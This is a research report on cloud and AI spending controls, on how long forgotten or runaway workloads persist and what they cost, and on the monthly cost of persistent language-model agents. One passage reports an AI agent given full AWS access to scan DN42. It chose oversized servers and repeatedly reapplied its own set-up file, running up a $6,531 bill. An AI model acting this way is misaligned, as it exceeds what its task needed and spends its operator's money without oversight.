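Developers who use language models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic pay through a separate console with different rules. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes spend alerts, which send a notification and let the program continue, and optional hard limits, which make further requests fail. A customer can set a hard limit for the whole organisation or for one project. Spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because requests aren't blocked instantly.

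The hard limits are recent, listed in OpenAI's *Changelog* under 22 July. Before that, customers complained in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that an earlier monthly cap had turned into an alert without notice. Someone who remembers setting a "limit" may therefore have had only an email alert.

Anthropic caps most customers' monthly spending by default. Its *Rate limits* page lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers, and new customers may start with a lower one. Customers with a custom arrangement have no monthly cap. Customers can set a lower limit for the organisation or for a workspace, a part of the account with its own members and keys. To get email notifications, somebody has to add one to a workspace and choose the amount that triggers it, according to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*.

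Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers can set a spend limit for the default workspace, which every organisation has. The workspace guide says they can't, while the rate-limits page describes such a limit but warns that it may miss some usage. A limit for the whole organisation covers all usage, so it is the safer choice for someone who has never created a second workspace.

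These caps protect customers from large bills, but they rarely affect a cheap, steady program. A program that uses $60 of Claude a month reaches 12% of the $500 cap, and the count resets on the first of the next month. It could run for ten years, at a total cost of $7,200, without reaching the cap.

OpenAI and Anthropic allow requests again when a new month begins, so a runaway program that is still sending them can spend up to the cap each month. With a $500 cap, that could cost $6,000 over a year. Google Cloud's block prevents this because it stays in place until somebody lifts it.

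### A $30,141 bill without an alert

An alert also has to cover the type of charge. Until August 2026, AWS's anomaly detection left out one of the most likely sources of a large AI bill, the use of models such as Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is an AWS service that offers language models from several companies.

Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells cost-management software, describes a customer who began experimenting with Claude on Bedrock in April 2026. The customer had already set up anomaly detection for AWS services, with thresholds of $100 and 40%, but it never sent an alert. The invoice thirty days later included $30,141.33 for Bedrock and $675.07 for other AWS services. The experiments had also used up $8,026.54 of promotional credit.

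The tool missed the Bedrock charges even though they averaged about $1,000 a day, ten times the minimum for an alert. AWS bills for Claude through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, and the tool didn't monitor Marketplace charges. Before the change in August, AWS's user guide listed Claude on Bedrock as an example of what the tool left out and advised customers to use a budget instead. Someone who switched on monitoring for "AWS services" could easily assume that it covered a model they were using inside an AWS service.

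AWS (2026) closed this gap on 19 August. The tool now automatically tracks third-party models on Bedrock for customers who already have the standard service monitor. The change applies in AWS's commercial regions outside China, but not in its US government regions.

The new coverage might not have helped the April customer much. If Bedrock was new to the account, the tool would still have needed 10 days of history, and at the average rate the customer would have spent about $10,000 by then. If the spending was also steady, the tool might have treated $1,000 a day as normal. A $500 budget alert wouldn't have needed any history.

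The tool still doesn't cover other Marketplace charges. Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*, a study note for an AWS exam, describes the Bedrock models as an exception and recommends a budget for the rest. A customer who buys a non-Bedrock AI product through Marketplace could therefore still get a large bill without an anomaly alert.

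## What do data on idle resources show about price and persistence?

Nobody appears to have published the monthly chance that somebody finds an unattended workload, broken down by price, which would be the most direct test of whether cheap workloads persist. Microsoft has data showing that cheap databases outlast expensive ones, but the data cover databases in general, not forgotten ones specifically. IBM researchers have studied unattended machines, but they didn't report what each one cost or how long it had been idle.

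### What a direct test would look like

Suppose a researcher could follow 1,000 forgotten workloads at each of three prices, starting on the day each became unattended. If the claim is right, the results might look like these invented numbers.

| Monthly price | Chance of being found each month | Still running after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 3% | 833 | 694 | 481 |
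| $50 | 10% | 531 | 282 | 80 |
| $500 | 30% | 118 | 14 | 0 |

If price made no difference, the three rows would be the same. If every owner noticed charges only at $100 or more, the $5 and $50 rows would match and the $500 row would differ.

A real study would end while some workloads were still running, so their full lifetimes would be unknown. Statisticians call these cases right-censored. Leaving them out would make lifetimes look too short, because the workloads that last longest are the most likely to be running at the end. The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which calculates the share that survives each month among the workloads still under observation, then multiplies those shares together:

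S(t) = the product of (n − d) / n over every month up to t

Here *n* is the number of resources under observation when people look for them that month, and *d* is the number they find. Suppose owners find 30 of 1,000 servers in the first month. The researcher then loses track of another 170, leaving 800, and owners find 24 of those in the second month. The estimated share still running is 970/1,000 × 776/800, or about 94%.

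The researcher would also have to record when somebody noticed a workload, not only when somebody deleted it. *GCP Orphaned Resources*, a guide from nOps, which sells cost tools, suggests deleting most leftover resources if nobody objects within seven days, but getting a named person's approval for anything above $100 a month. A team that follows this advice might notice an expensive disk sooner than a cheap one and still take longer to delete it.

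### Cheap databases last longer at Microsoft

*Survivability of Cloud Databases* (Picado, Lang and Thayer, 2018) applied the Kaplan-Meier method to databases that customers created on Microsoft's Azure cloud over five months. Microsoft sold them in three editions, Basic, Standard and Premium, in increasing order of price. The paper excluded databases that lasted two days or less, because some customers create and delete those constantly.

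Customers deleted Basic databases much more slowly than Premium ones. About 68% of Basic databases lasted more than 30 days, compared with about 55% of Standard and 35% of Premium. Picado and colleagues show the results as curves, so these percentages are estimates based on their test of prediction software. They compared the software with a program that labelled databases "long-lived" at random. A random label is right about as often as long-lived databases occur, so the program's success rate approximates their share.

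This pattern fits the claim, but other things could explain it. Most of these databases were presumably in use, so a customer who deleted a Premium database may have finished a two-week project rather than noticed a forgotten database. Companies may also buy expensive databases for short, heavy jobs and cheap ones for small websites that run for years.

The way customers managed the Premium databases they kept is a better sign that price attracts attention. They commonly moved them to a cheaper edition before a quiet period and back afterwards, so they must have been watching the cost. Few Basic and Standard databases changed edition, although the comparison isn't quite fair because a Basic database has no cheaper edition to move to.

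Within each edition, the customer seems to matter more than the price. The prediction software had each database's performance level, which affects its price, but the most useful information was the customer's history, such as how long their other databases had lasted. Some cheap databases also ended for reasons other than someone noticing a steady charge. The curves drop at around 120 days, mainly for Basic and Standard databases, which Picado and colleagues attribute partly to special offers ending.

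The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (Uhlig, Braun and Wählisch, 2025) covers about 48,000 virtual machines in one region of the software company SAP's own cloud. Their lifetimes ranged from a few minutes to several years, and small machines didn't consistently have shorter or longer lifetimes than large ones.

Size is only a rough guide to price, and many of SAP's users are internal teams who may never see a bill. Uhlig and colleagues collected the lifetimes afterwards, from a single snapshot of the system, so they don't have the full history. SAP's large in-memory databases, which companies tend to keep for a long time, are concentrated among the biggest machines. Their long lives could hide any tendency for owners to find large forgotten machines sooner.

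### Subscriptions and replaced cards

The SAP and Microsoft data can't separate people who still want a service from people who have stopped thinking about it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) comes close to doing so for ten consumer subscriptions by using card replacements. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the old payment details stop working and the customer has to decide whether to renew. According to Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, cancellations rose from 2% in a typical month to at least 8% in a month when the card changed.

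The people who cancelled had been paying until then, so many probably no longer wanted the service. Some may have wanted it, but not enough to type in a new card number. Einav and colleagues model both inattention and the effort of switching and estimate that these obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers.

The same method could test the claim about cloud workloads. If cheap servers persist because people forget them, a card replacement should cause a larger jump in deletions among $5 servers than among $500 ones. The subscription study doesn't make the equivalent comparison between cheap and expensive subscriptions. In a discussion of the paper, Strulov-Shlain notes that it doesn't explore differences between the ten services, and that the comparison wouldn't be clean even with much more data.

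### The IBM studies of inactive machines

IBM researchers asked machine owners which of their machines nobody was using. The smaller study, *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection* (Shen, Young and colleagues, 2016), covered 51 machines belonging to eight people in IBM's research division and found that 18 of them (35%) were unproductive. With so few machines and owners, the true share in that cloud could easily have been a quarter or a half.

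The owners often mislabelled their machines at first, calling eight unproductive machines productive and making the opposite mistake once. Shen and colleagues then showed them which programs were running on each machine and what those programs connected to, and settled the labels after several rounds of checking. The owners made these mistakes even though they had been asked directly about their own machines, so a larger bill might not have been enough to correct them.

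The larger study covers the 750 IBM machines mentioned earlier. In *A Supervised Learning Model for Identifying Inactive VMs*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues collected data from each machine every four hours for four weeks, and surveyed the roughly 200 owners to find out which machines were active. They count 472 machines as active and 278, or 37%, as inactive. It is unclear from the paper whether these counts come from the owners' answers or the software's classifications. If they come from the software, its error rates imply that the true inactive share was a little over 40%.

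The software was also less accurate than the headline figure of 90% suggests, because that figure is only the share of active machines it recognised. It wrongly classed 47 active machines as inactive, and the other published rates imply that it classed another 90 to 100 inactive machines as active. That makes roughly 140 errors, nearly twice as many as 90% overall accuracy would mean.

The software immediately classified a machine as inactive if it had no reboot in six months, no login in three months, no significant programs and no outside connections during the study. In a separate sample of 70 machines, these rules identified only 5–7% of the inactive ones. Most idle machines therefore had at least one recent reboot or login, significant program or outside connection.

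Neither study reports each machine's price or age. Kim and colleagues point out that employees often pay little or nothing for machines in a private cloud, so prices might not have helped much anyway.

The closest figure to a price is an estimate that following the software's recommendations would cut the cost of the machines by 23%. If every machine cost the same, removing 37% of them would save 37%. The estimate could be lower because idle machines were cheaper than average, but Kim and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for active machines that owners would switch off by mistake, and some of the recommendations were to shrink a machine, not delete it. The published figures don't separate these effects.

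Both studies also took place in a research division, where people start many machines for experiments. Kim and colleagues suggest this is one reason their share was higher than the 30% in an earlier study of company data centres. *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) describes that earlier result: about 30% of 4,000 servers at five sites did no useful computing over six months in 2014. Each of those servers had therefore been idle for at least half a year, but the 30% combines servers of every price.

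### Newer data and headline waste figures

Cloud companies now have far more data than the IBM researchers did, but they publish it as shares of spending. AWS (2026) analysed more than 71,000 customers who had opted in, and scored each on the percentage of its spending that was already efficient. The median score in May was 83.

The missing 17 points don't measure forgotten workloads, because a customer can lose points by running a busy server without buying the available discount. AWS also warns that customers who have bought discounts for most of their servers can have a high score even if some of those servers are idle.

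AWS defines a virtual machine as idle if, over the previous 14 days, its processor use peaked below 5% and its network traffic stayed under 5 megabytes a day. This definition doesn't distinguish between a machine that has been idle for two weeks and one that has been idle for four years. The report doesn't include the number of idle machines, their cost or how long they had been idle.

Some customers can't get the ages from their own tools either. In IBM Ideas' *SyncAwsEc2Volume* (2026), a request on IBM's feedback site, a customer of the cost tool Cloudability asked to see how long each AWS disk had been unattached. The customer said the existing reports showed a disk's cost but not whether it had been unattached for two hours or 30 days. IBM replied in July that this would require tracking the tool didn't do, and set the request aside for future consideration.

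The best-known figures come from surveys. Flexera (2026), which sells cost-management software, says that companies waste 29% of their cloud spending, and that the share has risen for the first time in five years because of AI workloads. The 753 respondents estimated the 29% from their own view of what spending was avoidable (TechInformed), and people who can't identify their idle machines are unlikely to know exactly what those machines cost.

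Even a perfectly measured 29% couldn't settle the question, because different kinds of waste can add up to the same total. On a monthly bill of $100,000, 29% is $29,000. That could be nine forgotten machines with an H100 GPU, at the prices given earlier, or about 8,000 idle AWS addresses. It could also come entirely from busy servers that are larger than necessary, with nothing forgotten.

### Why a list of leftovers is mostly cheap items

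A company that lists its forgotten workloads will probably find that most are cheap. The company may just create more cheap workloads than expensive ones, so the list alone doesn't show that cheap ones survive longer.

SAP had 28,446 machines with four processor cores or fewer and 738 with more than 64, a ratio of about 39 to 1. If owners forgot the same proportion of each group, a list of forgotten machines would have about 39 small ones for every very large one, even if owners found both equally quickly. When size is measured by memory, though, the largest class outnumbered the smallest, with 2,184 machines to 991, and most of the rest were in between.

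These are also counts of machines that existed during the study, not of machines created. A type of machine can be common because people start many of them or because each one lasts a long time. If a company forgets a constant number of workloads each month, and has a constant chance of finding each one, the number on the list settles at

number on the list = number forgotten per month / chance of finding each one per month

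Suppose that every month a company forgets 100 workloads costing $5 a month each and five costing $500 a month each. The table shows three invented cases, with the figure for the $5 workloads first in each pair.

| | Found equally often | Expensive ones found less often | Expensive ones found more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being found each month | 10% and 10% | 10% and 5% | 5% and 20% |
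| Number on the list | 1,000 and 50 | 1,000 and 100 | 2,000 and 25 |
| Cheap share of the list | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Cheap share of wasted spending | 17% | 9% | 44% |
| Share forgotten for at least a year | 28% and 28% | 28% and 54% | 54% and 7% |

In all three cases, cheap workloads make up more than 90% of the list, and expensive ones account for most of the wasted money. This is true both where cheap workloads disappear faster and where they persist longer. Someone might therefore conclude from the number of items alone that cheap workloads persist longer, or from the spending alone that expensive ones do.

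The last row does separate the cases. If cheap workloads survive longer, a larger share of them should have been unattended for a long time, however many the company creates. A company could check this with a single list of workloads that showed when each became unattended. Creation dates aren't enough, because a five-year-old database may have lost its last user yesterday.

The comparison also assumes that the company forgets workloads at a steady rate. If its developers began using $5 servers only six months ago, none of those servers could be a year old, even if nobody had noticed any of them. Persistent agents are new enough for this to be a problem.

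## At what cost have forgotten and runaway workloads been caught?

The published cases show no single dollar amount at which people catch these workloads. A student noticed a forgotten server because of a $10.01 charge, while the head of technology at a small software company saw an avoidable $400 monthly cost and ignored it. People caught most of the runaway workloads within a month or two, but two at large companies ran for several months and cost nearly $1 million and $1.8 million.

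Many of these cases include the price, how long the workload ran and why somebody finally looked, details that the datasets on idle machines lack. Most are first-hand accounts, and a few come from consultancies that sell this kind of work.

### Steady charges below $100 a month

Reece (2020), a software developer, was trying to lower his AWS bill when he found a tiny server that had run "basically unused" for three years. He doesn't give its price, but at DigitalOcean's minimum of $4 a month, three years would cost $144. He says the server stayed up so long because he didn't know where to put its data, so he may have put off a decision as well as forgotten about the server.

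In *My powered off droplet has been charging me for the last 6 months!!*, a post on DigitalOcean's forum, ignaciocasal (2019) describes switching off an old server and noticing six months later that the charges had continued. DigitalOcean charges for a server until the customer destroys it. This user had already decided to stop paying, so had no reason to look for the charge.

Mike Young tells a similar story in a thread started by Berry, *Tell me your surprise AWS bill story*. AWS charged Young $50 a month for almost two years, or nearly $1,200, for a side project Young had already shut off. The account was tied to a deactivated email address, so Young couldn't log in. AWS support didn't solve the problem, and Young eventually cancelled the credit card. Young may have noticed the charge long before it ended, so two years is an upper limit on how long it took to notice.

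The longest case was reported in a post called *Cancel everything* on AWS's user forum. The user says they never used the account, but charges built up on it for nine years, until AWS threatened to suspend it. The post doesn't include the total. The user had paid for only one month, so they had no regular card charge to notice.

Free credit can hide a charge too. Laveenk16, a student on DigitalOcean's forum, forgot to delete a $12-a-month test server, and it used up their student-programme credits. When a pending $10.01 charge appeared, the student deleted everything and asked whether DigitalOcean could waive the charge.

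Jones (2025), who edits a website about databases, describes in *Cleaning Up the Cloud* how a late-payment notice led him to forgotten workloads. He tries to keep his projects on Microsoft's cloud below $150 a month. He received the notice because Microsoft had stopped applying his free credits and he had changed credit cards. When he checked everything he had running, he found an "astounding" number of old experiments. Many of the resources had been created automatically alongside something else, and he didn't recognise their names. He writes that if the card had still worked, he might have paid for a few months before noticing. The card change had a similar effect to the replaced cards in the subscription study.

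A monthly charge can also distract from larger annual ones. The blog Signal Over Noise describes a web-hosting bill of about £8.50 a month that had never made its author "look twice". When a domain renewal and a bill for a security certificate arrived in the same week, the author asked the hosting company's software for a list of everything on the account, and found six certificates at about £30 a year each and a forgotten add-on. These came to about £180 a year, compared with £102 for the hosting, but the payments were spread across the year.

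Some small charges are caught quickly. *Using AWS billing to track down lost resources* describes how Brabban deleted a database system in January 2025 and noticed within weeks that the account still cost a couple of dollars a day. AWS forecast a bill of $64.68 for the month, almost all of it for private network connections that Brabban had expected the deletion to remove. Brabban had little else in the account and makes a habit of looking into costs. The charge was only about $15 a month higher than Young's, so price probably doesn't explain why Brabban's lasted weeks and Young's lasted almost two years.

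### Larger steady charges

Ellis (2024), in *Reducing our AWS bill by $100,000*, describes a cost review at Fathom Analytics, a small company that sells website statistics. One item was $4,800 a year for delivering data in Europe, compared with $488 for the rest of the world. Ellis had seen the figure and "just ignored it", thinking European traffic might have grown. The cause was the company's own servers, which were exchanging lists of blocked addresses more than 100 million times a month.

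Fathom was also paying $7,000 a year for activity logs that nobody used. Ellis had noticed that cost too, but for a long time he blamed the wrong software for it. Both costs came from a system in daily use, not from forgotten servers. Still, they show that somebody can notice a cost of $400 or $583 a month and leave it in place, even though it is far above the $50 break-even price in the earlier example.

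Ray reacted much faster to a larger charge. In *My First AWS "Free Tier" hosting bill was $900*, he describes setting up several AWS services with their default settings and leaving them idle for a month because he wasn't ready to launch his website. He expected to pay only for what he used, and learned otherwise from his first bill, which was $975.25.

Companies have overlooked more expensive leftovers. In *Why a deleted backup Lambda kept billing 9,400 EBS snapshots*, Javed describes a company that was paying $1,830 a month for old disk copies 13 months after it deleted the program that made them. Javed attributes the 9,408 copies to two disks copied daily for 400 days, but that would make only 800.

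*The $1M AWS Cost Mistake That Changed Everything*, from the consultancy The Scale Factory, describes a client that was paying $4,000 a month for a group of search servers that somebody had started for a performance test and forgotten. The consultant found them within ten minutes by looking at the ten AWS services on which the client spent the most, and the client switched them off during the review. The Scale Factory sells such reviews and benefits from telling this story, but the case suggests that nobody had been checking even the most expensive lines on a $30,000 bill.

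Berry describes an AI company that left some large GPU machines on and spent $80,000 in two weeks, which makes them the most expensive forgotten machines among these cases. Promotional credits covered the first $50,000, which would have lasted about nine days at an even rate of spending, and the company owed AWS the other $30,000 in cash.

FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Detection at Multi-Million Dollar Cloud Spend Scale* describes an expensive workload that was new rather than forgotten. A remote team at a pharmaceutical company started three very large machines to test databases. They cost about $98,000 a month on a bill of over $3.5 million, but the total didn't rise because the central finance team had just bought discounts for other machines. An anomaly tool found the machines the same day because their cost was new, and the testers turned out not to need such powerful ones.

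### Runaway workloads on small accounts

In May 2026, somebody gave an AI agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. According to InfoQ, the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly reapplied its own set-up file, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

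The operator may have had warnings other than the card charge. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes members of the network arguing with the agent and deliberately wasting its time. It discusses the bill after describing the operator's decision to shut the agent down. Members also estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the scan. If the agent had chosen that server and left it running, the operator might have had no reason to check.

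InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and had been experimenting with a chatbot it expected to cost less than $100. Attackers stole access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude, which cost $14,000 in a day. Again, the card charge revealed the problem.

In Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, describes publishing a small service on Google Cloud and leaving it online for months. Davies had set an alert for a budget of A$10. An attacker found the service and sent more than 60,000 requests through it overnight. By the time the alert arrived the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to Davies's card, and the bill eventually reached A$25,673 (about US$18,400). Google automatically raised the account's spending limit as the spending grew,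 but has since waived the charge.

Some runaways don't involve AI. In *Whiteboard Confessional*, Quinn describes how his friend Chris Short's website, which normally cost $10 to $30 a month, ran up a $2,700 monthly bill in 2020. Somebody or something had downloaded 30 terabytes from it in two days, and Short found out from the bill.

A similar fault cost more because the owner was slow to read the invoice. In *How I Got Pwned by My Cloud Costs*, Hunt describes how a file on his security website grew too large for the service that normally stored copies of it, so Microsoft charged him for each download. The extra charges averaged about A$350 a day from 20 December 2021. The invoice arrived on 10 January, but illness in his household kept him from reading it for another ten days, which added about A$3,500 to the bill, out of a total of A$11,000. Hunt already knew he was paying far too much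 to store logs and had left that steady cost alone, but he stopped the download charges on the day he investigated them.

In the last case on a small account, the agent was attended. Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, for *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*. Jenkins was using Claude to write code over a weekend, and his prepaid balance automatically refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. He noticed the spending when he glanced at a usage dashboard during dinner. Many of his staff have spending limits, but he doesn't. Someone who had stopped using the agent would have had less reason to open the dashboard.

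### Runaway workloads at larger organisations

The Register's *One bad click sent AWS bill into the stratosphere* describes a team of developers who normally paid AWS between $1,000 and $2,000 a month for temporary servers that tested their software. The bills had been predictable for years, so the developers stopped checking them closely. One of them accidentally changed a setting so that each server left its disk behind when it shut down, and hundreds of disks accumulated. After two months and $40,000, the organisation that sponsored the team's AWS account emailed to ask what had changed.

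The Scale Factory describes a case at a large enterprise where intruders took over a test account and mined bitcoin for months, at a cost of nearly $1 million. The company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on cloud services and found the mining only during a thorough cost audit.

An Amazon project to match authors with product listings spent $1.8 million on Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task*, which cites a Financial Times article. The project went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $188,000, and nobody noticed the problem for about five months. Two other projects overspent by $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon said these were isolated examples of teams learning to use a new technology.

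The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* gives a general reason why such errors last. Faulty code often crashes, but a model that receives the same request repeatedly keeps answering, and each answer adds to the bill. Neither outlet says this is what went wrong with the author project.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out cases without a price. For short bursts of spending, the monthly rate is what the workload would have cost if it had continued for 30 days. Shares are estimates based on the figures in each account. Foreign currencies are converted only where the source gives a dollar equivalent.

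| Case | Monthly rate | Share of bill | Time until discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forgotten, idle or avoidable* | | | | |
| Student's test server | $12 | Unknown | Unknown | First charge after credits ran out |
| Website certificates and add-on | £15, paid yearly | Up to 64% | Unknown | Two annual bills in one week |
| Young's side project | $50 | Unknown | Up to 2 years | Unknown |
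| Brabban's network connections | $65 | Nearly all | Weeks | Higher bill than expected |
| Fathom's European traffic | $400 | At most 5% | Unknown | Seen and ignored until a cost review |
| Fathom's unused logs | $583 | At most 7% | Unknown | Seen, but explained only in a cost review |
| Ray's idle servers | $975 | All | 1 month | First bill |
| Old disk copies | $1,830 | Unknown | 13 months | Unknown |
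| Search servers | $4,000 | 13% | Unknown | Ten-minute cost review |
| AI company's GPUs | $171,000 | Unknown | 2 weeks | Unknown |
| *Newly started* | | | | |
| Database test machines | $98,000 | 2.8% | Same day | Anomaly alert |
| *Runaway* | | | | |
| Jenkins's coding agent | $4,300, if repeated every weekend | Unknown | Same weekend | Usage dashboard |
| Hunt's downloads | $7,600 | Unknown | 1 month | Monthly invoice, read late |
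| Leftover test disks | $18,000–$19,000 | 90–95% | 2 months | Question from the sponsor |
| Short's downloads | $40,500 | 99% | By the end of the month | Monthly bill |
| DN42 agent | $196,000 | Unknown | 1 day | Card charge |
| Amazon's author project | $360,000 | Perhaps 0.07% of AI spending | 5 months | Unknown |
| Agency's stolen keys | $420,000 | 99.9% | About a day | Card charge |
| Davies's online service | $552,000 | Nearly all | Overnight | Budget alert |
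| Bitcoin mining | $83,000–$333,000, if it ran for 3–12 months | Roughly 1–5% of yearly spending | Months | Cost audit |

Fathom saved about $7,900 a month in total, so its monthly bill must have been at least that high. The upper limits on its two shares are based on that minimum. The Amazon figure compares the project's average monthly cost with the $500 million Amazon reportedly spent on AI in a single month, according to Lichtenberg.

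The table only weakly supports the idea that cheap forgotten workloads last longest. The $50 charge lasted up to two years and the GPUs two weeks, but the $65 charge lasted only weeks and the $1,830 one more than a year. The search servers could have run for a month or for five years. The two longest runaway cases were also among the most expensive.

### Dollars or share of the bill?

Whether a workload gets noticed may depend on its share of the bill and on whether somebody is responsible for that part of the budget, rather than on its price in dollars. These cases fit that explanation better.

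People reacted very differently to costs of similar size. Ray noticed $975 at the first bill, when it was the whole bill. Fathom tolerated $583, which was at most 7% of its bill. Short asked AWS for help as soon as he saw a $2,700 charge, while The Scale Factory's client overlooked $4,000 a month. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, says his clients get similar surprises all the time and hardly care. A $3,000 surprise is 0.15% of a $2 million bill, and he says it's hard even to find among the account's other changes.

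But a charge can make up a large share of the bill without anyone noticing. The leftover disks made up at least 90% of the developers' charges and still accumulated for two months. The people who had caused the charges had stopped looking at the bill, which was paid by others who didn't run the servers. Amazon's project cost nearly ten times its budget, so anyone who compared the two should have seen the problem long before the fifth month. By contrast, the pharmaceutical company had a central team responsible for monitoring costs, and with a tool built for that purpose, the team found a 2.8% increase in a day.

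How noticeable a cost is also depends on which bill it is compared with. The mining cost was a few percent of the enterprise's yearly spending, but it was all in a single test account, where it was probably most of the bill. Someone responsible for that account's budget might have noticed within a month.

The two readings are hard to separate when one person pays the whole bill, because a workload's dollar cost and its share of the bill rise together. If someone's other cloud services cost $20 a month, a forgotten workload would be 20% of the bill at $5, 71% at $50 and 96% at $500. On a company's $100,000 bill, all three would be below 1%. The claim that cheap workloads persist could therefore be right for households and small businesses even if people respond to share rather than dollars.

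People who pay the whole bill themselves also compare a charge with what they expected to pay and what they can afford. The student reacted to a new charge of $10.01, while the owner of the £8.50 hosting plan was used to a similar amount and had never looked at it closely. Jenkins said that $1,000 wasn't much but was annoying for a single weekend.

Companies can respond to dollar amounts as well. In *How a Single EC2 Flag Saved Us 33% of Our AWS Cost*, Chang (2026) recalls that his startup at first spent little time on a vague category of AWS charges because "the absolute number was small". The category kept growing faster than the rest of the bill, and fixing the cause eventually cut the company's AWS costs by a third. The category's dollar cost and its share of the bill were both rising, so it's unclear from this case which mattered more.

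A review of the largest items on a bill uses both measures. The $4,000 search servers were among the top ten services on a $30,000 bill. On the pharmaceutical company's $3.5 million bill, they would have been 0.1% of the total, and such a review might well have missed them.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

People are more likely to write about a $14,000 bill than a $14 one. The Chief I/O's *10 AWS Billing Horror Stories (Painfully Real)* is a typical collection. Nine of its ten stories include an amount. The smallest is 14,935 rupees, or less than $200, and the next is Short's $2,700. The lowest monthly or yearly rate it gives is Fathom's $7,000 a year for logs. People may also catch forgotten $10 servers but have no reason to write about them.

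Selective reporting can also make cheap workloads seem to last longer than they do. If people wrote only about losses of at least $1,000, a $50-a-month workload would have to run for 20 months to be reported, while a $5,000-a-month workload would have to run for only six days. The published cheap workloads would then last longer than the published expensive ones even if owners found both equally quickly. The first-hand accounts of small charges partly avoid this problem, since nobody posted about $10.01 because the loss was large. But people are more likely to write about a tiny server that ran for three years than one that ran for three weeks, so the small cases probably overstate how long such charges usually last.

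Consultancies and cost specialists also choose their examples, and they have less reason to publicize reviews that found nothing or machines that detection tools missed. The Scale Factory describes a cost review that found $4,000 a month in ten minutes, and the FinOps Foundation uses the pharmaceutical company to explain the value of anomaly detection.

Published cases include only workloads that someone found, so they leave out the longest-lasting ones at every price. This omission matters most for cheap workloads, if they really are harder to notice. The closest example of a missing case is Davies's service, which sat online for months without drawing attention. Davies learned that it was still there only because an attacker drove up its cost.

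## What does a persistent language-model agent cost per month?

At December 2026 list prices, an agent that wakes every half hour and finds nothing to do costs between about $1 and $81 a month in model charges, depending on the model. A small server to run it on adds about $4. If the agent sends the model a long conversation history every time it wakes, the cost can exceed $1,000 a month, although discounts for repeated text can remove most of that.

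OpenClaw, an open-source program created by Peter Steinberger, is a well-known persistent agent. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, connects a language model to chat apps, email and other tools, and can act on a schedule.

### The parts of the bill

Hosting costs cover the computer that runs the agent's program. This computer can be small because the language model usually runs on its provider's machines. In *Estimate the Cost of Running AI Agents*, the hosting company Railway estimates that one always-on agent costs about $4 a month: $3 for 0.3 gigabytes of memory and $1 for an average of 5% of a processor. That is a vendor's estimate, but DigitalOcean's smallest server also starts at $4. Railway estimates $10 to $30 a month for a fuller set-up with databases and file storage.

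Model providers charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word. They charge one price for input, the text sent to the model, and a higher price for output, the text it writes. The input includes the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and any earlier conversation the program sends. A short question can therefore use thousands of input tokens.

Some tools have their own fees. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list web searches at $10 per 1,000, plus the charge for the tokens in the results.

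The total is:

monthly cost = hosting + paid tools + calls per month × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

### How a heartbeat works

A *heartbeat* is a scheduled model call in which a persistent agent checks whether it has anything to do. Earlier in 2026, OpenClaw ran one every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for users who logged in through an Anthropic account. Each heartbeat prompted the model to read and follow a checklist, or to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw normally hid that reply, so the user paid for the call without seeing any result.

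OpenClaw has since retired the separate heartbeat feature, and its *Heartbeat migration* describes an upgrade tool that turns existing heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. The standard set-up still creates one job, "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval. This job does the same work as the heartbeat, so the older name still fits.

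Both versions skip the model call if the checklist exists but is empty, so a user who leaves it empty may pay nothing for heartbeats. If there is no checklist, the call goes ahead, and the user pays for every heartbeat.

### The idle case

An agent that calls a model every 30 minutes makes 48 calls a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month. If each call uses 6,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the agent uses 8.64 million input tokens and 288,000 output tokens a month.

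An agent that uses 8.64 million input tokens and 288,000 output tokens a month costs about $30 at the price of Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4, which is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The same usage costs about $2.45 at $0.25 and $1 per million input and output tokens, and about $50 at $5 and $25. If each call has 100,000 input tokens instead of 6,000, the cost at $5 and $25 rises from about $50 to about $727.

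The table repeats the calculation with current prices. The prices for Google's and Meta's models and for GPT-6.1 Terra come from *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* by Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks prices across providers. The DeepSeek price comes from a blog post by Yotta Labs (2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly cost, 6,000 input tokens per call | Monthly cost, 100,000 input tokens per call |
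|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.01 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60, doubled at peak times | $1.77 | $26 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $10 | $145 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $15 | $218 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $20 | $291 |
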